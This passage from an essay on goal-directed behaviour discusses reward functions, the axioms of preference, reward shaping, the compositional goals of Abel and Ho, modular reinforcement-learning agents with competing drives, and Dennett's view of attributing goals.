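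The man's aim is coherent, and a reward function can express it if the description of the afternoon situation includes what he drank that morning. Failing to find a suitable reward function is therefore not evidence that an agent's goal is a patchwork, because the modeller may have left something out of the description.

In 2023 Bowling and colleagues worked out more generally which preferences a reward function can represent. According to Abel and Ho, the preferences must satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four conditions for choices between gambles, and a fifth about time. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must be transitive. No outcome may be so good or bad that its probability stops mattering, and combining both options with the same chance of a third must not reverse the preference between them. The fifth condition is roughly that putting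 the same experience before two possible futures only shrinks the difference in value between them by a discount factor.

The requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options is perhaps the most questionable for someone with unrelated criteria. A woman choosing between a career abroad and living near her parents may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people cannot always compare two experiences, and the economist Robert Aumann also objected to this requirement. The woman might never choose in a circle, but assigning a single number to each option still would not capture her preferences.

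Subgoals can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a woman wants to run a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat her previous day's time. If she gives herself a point for every minute she takes off her time but loses none for getting slower, she can earn ten points by slowing down by ten minutes and then speeding up again, and she can repeat this as often as she likes. If she also loses a point for every minute she slows down, the whole cycle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that intermediate rewards need this kind of structure to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. So for a hierarchy to be coherent, the values a person gives to subgoals have to fit the higher goal.

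### Combining goals before acting

Abel and Ho describe goals as compositional, meaning that people can combine them with one another and with what they know. For example, a runner who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will still train, but she will lengthen her runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she can add it to her routine without forming a new goal.

Their account is probably the strongest current alternative to Hommel's patchwork because it explains how goals with unrelated sources could still guide a coherent plan. The runner's ambition and her fear of injury may have nothing in common, but she looks for one course of action that serves both.

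Abel and Ho use an imaginary rat to show that combining goals differs from combining behaviours. One goal is to reach a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best path curves to one side to collect the blue cheese. The other goal is to reach the same large cheese and a small pink one on the other side. If the rat averaged the two paths, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals before planning its path, it would collect all three.

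GOALIATH doesn't average paths either, because one event file usually wins. But if a rat had stored only the two original paths, one of them could win and the rat would miss a small cheese. To collect all three, the rat would need a way to construct a new path, just as the woman in the earlier example would have to think of cooking for friends before that option could compete. Hommel could add a planning process, but then the criteria would have to guide the construction of the plan as well as the choice between stored actions.

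An experiment could test this by training rats on each pair of cheeses separately and then offering all three together. Rats that took an efficient new path on the first trial would have combined the goals before acting. Rats that kept to an old path, or learned the new one only gradually, would probably be selecting from stored actions. Abel and Ho do not report such an experiment, and they acknowledge that their paper does not fully explain how goals can be compositional and also guide rational behaviour.

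### One learner or several

A learning agent can have a single overall task and still use separate criteria internally. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compared two agents that had to satisfy several competing bodily needs in a simple simulated grid. One used a single network to learn how good each action was for all its needs together. The other had a separate module for each need, which estimated the future reward of every action for that need. This agent then took the action with the highest total across modules.

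The modular agent learned faster, needed less built-in random exploration and coped better with changes to its surroundings. The researchers suggest that the separate needs encouraged exploration. For example, an agent looking for water may go somewhere it would never have gone to find food, and discover food there. They expect the advantage to grow in more complex environments and with more needs, but they tested the agents only in a small artificial world.

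Adding up the modules' estimates can also go wrong, for much the same reason as averaging the rat's paths. Suppose a thirsty and hungry agent is at a junction with food on the left and water on the right, each worth 10 points, and the trial ends when it reaches either one. Each module estimates values as though it alone would choose all later actions, and a reward one step later is worth 90% as much. For the food module, going left is worth 10, going right is worth 0, and waiting is worth 9, because the agent could still go left afterwards. For the water module, going right is worth 10, going left is worth 0, and waiting is again worth 9. The totals are 10 for left, 10 for right and 18 for waiting, so the agent waits for ever. This invented example shows why modular agents need good coordination. The researchers used a simple sum and propose that a further learning agent could adjust each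 drive's weight.

The comparison shows that a composite of separate drives can sometimes perform a task better than a single learner can, so we can't infer that an agent represents one overall goal just because it satisfies its needs efficiently. It doesn't show that people's minds consist of such modules.

### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

A utility function fitted to an agent's choices does not show which goal the agent had in mind, even if the choices are perfectly consistent. Abel and Ho point out that the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more require much the same behaviour. But cooking at home more is easier to plan for, because a person can start by thinking of one dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. The utilities are also partly arbitrary, because doubling each one and adding five would predict the same choices, even between gambles.

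Some theorists nevertheless treat a goal as a real inner state, as Austin and Vancouver's definition does. This gives a modeller something to manipulate. Behaviour should change with the value of the outcome and with the ways of reaching it, as in the tests that Heyes and Dickinson proposed, and the modeller can predict how it will change in situations where the agent has not been observed. But the modeller also has to show that something in the agent corresponds to the goal, and successfully predicting the agent's usual behaviour does not show that.

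The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that attributing a goal to an agent could be justified even if the agent had no such inner item. An opponent can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move, which is far easier than following its program. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful and in a sense true, although the rival program contained no instruction to get its queen out early. Dennett considered such patterns more than inventions, because an observer who missed them would predict the program's behaviour less efficiently.

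Hommel accepts that such descriptions are efficient. Saying that a rat is trying to reach a place in a maze is much shorter than listing its movements. A modeller who needs only a short description can apply the same utility function to people, animals and companies, whatever goes on inside them. But the description might also fit Braitenberg's vehicles, and it gives little idea of how an agent will fail. Someone who knows only that a man wants a cup of coffee cannot predict that an interruption while he is adding cream will lead him to add sugar twice.

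Another possibility is that goal-directed behaviour has real causes in the brain, but no single state or location is the goal. Hommel cites Schurger and Uithol for the idea that such behaviour may emerge from many constraints provided by different, perhaps unrelated mechanisms. He also cites Uithol and colleagues' prediction that researchers may not find intentions in the brain. This possibility fits well with a composite of criteria. Hunger, an instruction and the sight of a cup could together produce a reach for the cup without any one of them representing the whole aim.

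A modeller who takes this view can include bodily states and surroundings that a purely goal-based model leaves out, and doesn't have to conclude that goals are fictions because no brain area contains them. But the model will be harder to test, because there may be no single state to measure or change. The modeller also has to explain how scattered influences stay coordinated when someone spends four years on a degree.

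The evidence that people anticipate the effects of their actions limits how well this view fits them, because a model of a person needs representations of outcomes as well as a description of behaviour. But a real representation can be spread across many units, as the coffee-making network's record of its task was. A goal with no single location could therefore still exist outside the observer's mind, and its parts could still work together.
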